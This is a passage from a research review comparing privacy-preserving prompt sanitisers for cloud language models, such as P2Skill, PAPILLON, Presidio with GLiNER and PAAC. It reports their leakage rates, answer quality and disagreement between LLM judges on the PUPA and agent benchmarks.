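Before the final evaluation, Ryu and colleagues wrote down three predictions. They expected answers from P2Skill with Gemma4 to compare well with GPT-4o's more often than answers from Presidio with GLiNER, PAPILLON with Llama3.2, or Gemma4 alone.

P2Skill beat PAPILLON and Presidio with GLiNER, but lost clearly to Gemma4 alone. On 36 prompts only P2Skill's answer was good enough, and on 148 only Gemma4's was. Following the rule in the evaluation plan for this outcome, the paper does not claim that P2Skill gives better answers than a local model.

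P2Skill's worst fault was returning nothing for 60 of the 600 prompts. In these cases, the first step kept the text the user had pasted but dropped the request, and the second step then labelled the remaining text as needing no answer. Letting the local model answer whenever the reply is empty would be an easy fix, and would raise P2Skill's score from 69.0% to 78.5%, still about nine points below Gemma4 alone. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from details lost in rewriting the tasks and combining the answers.

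The win over PAPILLON is weak evidence about which design is better, because PAPILLON ran on Llama3.2, a much weaker model than Gemma4. Ryu and colleagues chose Llama3.2 because it was the only one of their three models for which PAPILLON's developers had published instructions. When they later ran those instructions on Gemma4, PAPILLON's answers were no worse than GPT-4o's for 85.7% of prompts, compared with 69.0% for P2Skill, but it leaked 28.7% of the private values instead of 15.6%.

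### When the quality measures disagree

Presidio with GLiNER lost to the cloud model on more than half of the prompts, but its mean rating was 7.42, not far below the cloud model's 8.66. A pairwise comparison counts a slightly awkward letter and a useless one equally as losses, while a rating reflects how bad the answer is. If the answers that didn't lose matched the cloud model's average rating, the losing ones averaged about 2.3 points below it. Many of them were probably still usable.

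The two measures can rank systems differently. With Qwen3.5, P2Skill did at least as well as the cloud model more often than Presidio with GLiNER did (68.2% against 45.2%), but its mean rating was lower (7.15 against 7.42). With Gemma4, the empty replies lowered P2Skill's average. If the judge gave each of them the minimum of 1, the other 540 answers averaged about 8.3. The ratings are more useful to someone who can't tolerate an occasional blank reply, and the comparisons to someone who wants the best answer most of the time.

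The results also depend on which model judges the answers. Ryu and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation on 200 PUPA prompts with Claude Sonnet as the judge. Claude was much stricter, giving the cloud model's own answers an average of 5.95, compared with 8.60 from GPT-4o. The two judges' agreement on individual comparisons ranged from near chance to moderate. Both rated Gemma4 alone above P2Skill with Gemma4. For Llama3.2, however, GPT-4o put the local model 11 points ahead of P2Skill, while Claude put P2Skill 10 points ahead. Claude's scores may have favoured P2Skill because Claude had helped write the instructions, so it remains unclear whether P2Skill improves on a weak local model.

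### Leakage against how much of the request survives

Elmahallawy and colleagues also counted exact matches, on 664 PUPA prompts and 1,000 synthetic documents from AI4Privacy. They measured how many of the request's content words were still in the text sent to the cloud, and used this count instead of scoring the answers.

The comparison includes several methods that change most of the text. SEAL is a local model trained to imitate the rewriting system by Staab and colleagues. SanText+ and CusText replace words with randomly chosen similar ones, DP-MLM uses a language model to pick a random replacement for each word, and DP-Prompt regenerates the whole prompt with added randomness.

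| Method | PUPA: values leaked | PUPA: words retained | Synthetic: values leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Preempt | 63.8% | 99% | 37.1% |
| Veil-Then-Reveal | 27.0% | 95% | 2.9% |
| Rescriber | 27.0% | 93% | 2.8% |
| Hide and Seek | 19.8% | 86% | 5.2% |
| PAPILLON | 21.7% | 38% | 12.9% |
| Staab and colleagues' system | 6.5% | 62% | 1.9% |
| SEAL | 0.2% | 13% | 0.1% |
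| SanText+ | 51.5% | 84% | 46.6% |
| CusText | 55.0% | 45% | 65.2% |
| DP-MLM | 4.4% | 15% | 2.0% |
| DP-Prompt | 23.2% | 27% | 44.5% |
| InferDPT | 0.4% | 5% | 0.3% |

The original PUPA prompts score 95.1% because about 5% of the listed values don't appear word for word in their prompts. Preempt, which can't replace places, organisations or email addresses, sent more than half of the prompts unchanged.

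On PUPA, no method kept more than 86% of the words while leaking less than 20% of the private values. But counting words favours systems like Veil-Then-Reveal, which replace only the private values, because a good paraphrase can change many words and keep the meaning. One prompt asked which degree programmes would lead to a job at Boeing. The system by Staab and colleagues changed this to a question about programmes at unnamed universities and a career at "a major aerospace company", which hid every name and still got useful advice. SEAL removed any mention of degrees or aircraft, leaving only a question about which "options at different organizations" would suit someone who wants to lead a large group. DP-MLM's version included "Computer Johnson from Ivan University", and the model replied with a list of invented durations.

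The methods also differ in speed. On a powerful workstation, Veil-Then-Reveal added a median of 0.06 seconds to each request. Hide and Seek added 3.5 seconds, PAPILLON 28, the system by Staab and colleagues 37, and SEAL 76.

### Why real prompts leak so much more

Veil-Then-Reveal leaked 2.9% of the values in the synthetic documents but 27.0% of those in the real prompts. The replacement step is the same in both tests, so nearly all of the difference must come from detection. Rescriber, which received the same detected values, leaked almost exactly as much as Veil-Then-Reveal in each test.

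The synthetic test is easier partly because its count covers only the eight types of value that Veil-Then-Reveal is designed to replace. The documents come from templates, so names and numbers tend to appear in predictable places. Elmahallawy and colleagues also compared detector settings on this dataset, and the settings they used missed only 240 of 11,322 values.

PUPA's list contains the text that GPT-4o-mini redacted. It probably includes some harmless text and leaves out salaries and illnesses, so the 27.0% is only a rough guide. People also type carelessly. One prompt asks for an email to the "russian ministry of education", in lower case, which a detector that relies on capital letters could easily miss.

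Ryu and colleagues found a similar leak rate with different software, Presidio with GLiNER, which leaked 22.8% of the values in their 600 prompts. About 360 of those prompts were also in the other study. A good detector therefore seems to miss roughly a quarter of the values PUPA lists. These misses are spread over many prompts. Veil-Then-Reveal leaked nothing from 64.6% of prompts, so about one in three exposed at least one value.

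### Why the same system gets such different scores

PAPILLON's published leakage on PUPA ranges from 7.5% to 78.8%.

| Who ran it | Prompts | Local model | Leakage | Answers no worse than the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 237 | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 85.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 237 | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 60.9% |
| Li, Yu and Hirschberg | 237 | Llama-3.1-8B, before optimising | 24.9% | 74.7% |
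| Ryu and colleagues | 600 | Llama-3.2-3B, published instructions | 26.3% | 24.2% |
| Ryu and colleagues | 600 | Gemma4, published instructions | 28.7% | 85.7% |
| Ryu and colleagues | 600 | Gemma4, newly optimised instructions | 78.8% | 87.0% |
| Elmahallawy and colleagues | 664 | Published instructions | 21.7% | – |

The 78.8% comes from the fault in PAPILLON's optimising script. The script failed to count many leaks, so it chose instructions that copied private values. Leakage in the other rows is between 21% and 29%, except for the original paper's best result of 7.5%. That result needed a larger local model and instructions optimised for it, so a new user should not expect to match it without careful tuning.

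Optimising a system for measures other than leakage can increase leakage. When Li, Yu and Hirschberg optimised PAPILLON with Qwen2.5-7B for answer quality and group size, leakage on the 237 prompts rose from 35.1% to 66.5%, and quality fell slightly.

How leaks were counted explains little of the difference. Ryu and colleagues also applied PAPILLON's LLM judge to their results, and for PAPILLON with Llama-3.2-3B it put leakage at 28.8%, compared with 26.3% by exact matching. The choice of prompts may have mattered more in the test by Elmahallawy and colleagues. Their 664 prompts appear to be the set that PAPILLON's developers reserved for optimisation, and PAPILLON's published instructions were derived from 300 of them, which should favour PAPILLON.

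The quality scores differ mainly because they were measured against different target answers. PAPILLON with Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.9% in 2024 and 24.2% in 2026. The 2024 target was the reply the WildChat user had received from ChatGPT or GPT-4, while the 2026 target was a new answer from GPT-4o, which is probably harder to match. The judge, part of the prompt set and the version of the underlying software also changed.

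The rerun reversed the PRISM paper's main finding. Zhan and colleagues reported an average rating of 6.88 for PRISM and 5.09 for local models alone. On the same 160 prompts, Ryu and colleagues reported ratings of 5.86 to 6.29 for PRISM and 7.86 to 9.11 for their local models alone. Small models have improved a lot, and the original average included models as weak as TinyLlama. PRISM gains little from a better local model on the cloud route, where the released code returns a short outline as the final answer.

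Researchers who test competing systems have to adapt them, which can improve or worsen the systems' results. Ryu and colleagues improved Presidio by adding numbered placeholders and a map, but their versions of PRISM's two simpler noise methods gave the local model only the first 300 characters of the prompt, which may have lowered the quality of the output. Elmahallawy and colleagues replaced Rescriber's detector with their own. This made the comparison of replacement methods fairer but hid a weakness in Rescriber, whose original detector missed 17% of the values in the synthetic documents, compared with 2% for theirs.

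### Is PUPA too easy?

On PUPA, GPT-4o rated Gemma4's answers at 8.64 and its own at 8.66. If Gemma4, which runs on a laptop, did as well on other kinds of prompts and against newer hosted models, sending anything to the cloud would add risk for almost no benefit, whatever the sanitiser. PUPA consists mostly of letters, emails and business texts, however, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-4o's ratings may also be too generous to show a difference, since Claude, the stricter judge, rated Gemma4 below GPT-4o. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test prompts chosen to be too hard for the local model.

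The gap between local and hosted models is wider on harder questions. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on its own gave answers no worse than GPT-4o's for 89.9% of general prompts, but it scored 32 points below GPT-4o on the medical exam questions. Even after Presidio redacted those questions, GPT-4o got 64.2% right, more than any of the three local models managed alone. Redaction lowered GPT-4o's score by 15 points, although 95% of the details that Huang and colleagues had marked as necessary were still in the text.

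The gap is wider still when a model has to work through many steps. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer cloud model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a local model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, as agents. The tests were two sets of customer service tasks, one for an airline and one for an online shop, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.

PAAC has the cloud model plan each step using placeholders that describe each value's role. If Alice wants to know her bank balance after rent, the cloud model writes a step that subtracts RENT from BALANCE. The user's device puts in the real numbers and runs the calculation. The local model then summarises the result, and the device replaces any private values in the summary before sending it back.

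The table shows the results when the sanitisers had to hide names, email addresses, dates and similar identifiers. The first two rows show each model alone with nothing hidden.

| Method | Airline: solved | Airline: leaked | Shop: solved | Shop: leaked | GAIA: solved | GAIA: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 88.7% | All | 59.6% | All | 48.3% | All |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 49.3% | None | 37.7% | None | 5.0% | None |
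| Gemini with a pattern-based sanitiser | 64.0% | 47.4% | 31.3% | 21.8% | 36.7% | 16.8% |
| PAPILLON, adapted for agents | 54.7% | 90.5% | 40.9% | 95.1% | 26.7% | 87.5% |
| PRISM, adapted for agents | 49.3% | 53.5% | 10.5% | 28.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% |
| PAAC | 64.7% | 5.6% | 69.3% | 5.6% | 23.3% | 20.2% |

The cloud model is useful here, since PAAC solved 15 to 32 percentage points more of the tasks than the local model alone. But hiding the identifiers lowered PAAC's score by at least 20 points on each set of tasks. With nothing hidden, it solved 84.7% of the airline tasks, 89.8% of the shop tasks and 58.3% of the GAIA questions. PAAC's lead over Gemini on the shop tasks comes from how it divides the work, since it was already 30 points ahead with nothing hidden.

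PAPILLON's very high leakage doesn't show how much it would leak in normal use. Its developers designed it for single requests, and an agent often needs the exact booking or order number that PAPILLON is supposed to leave out. The GAIA figures are rough because Yuan and colleagues used only 20 GAIA questions. A version of PAAC that works on several parts of a question at once solved 58.3% of them, with 29.3% leakage.

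PAAC also tests calculation on the user's side. On 100 school maths problems with the numbers hidden, it got 99.3% right on average over three runs, compared with 50.7% for PAPILLON and 42.0% for PRISM, whose noise changes the numbers. PAAC still let 13.4% of the numbers through.

This works because the device can do the arithmetic with the real values. A trip to a hidden destination is harder to plan this way, and Yuan and colleagues note that PAAC then needs tools for maps, flights and web searches.
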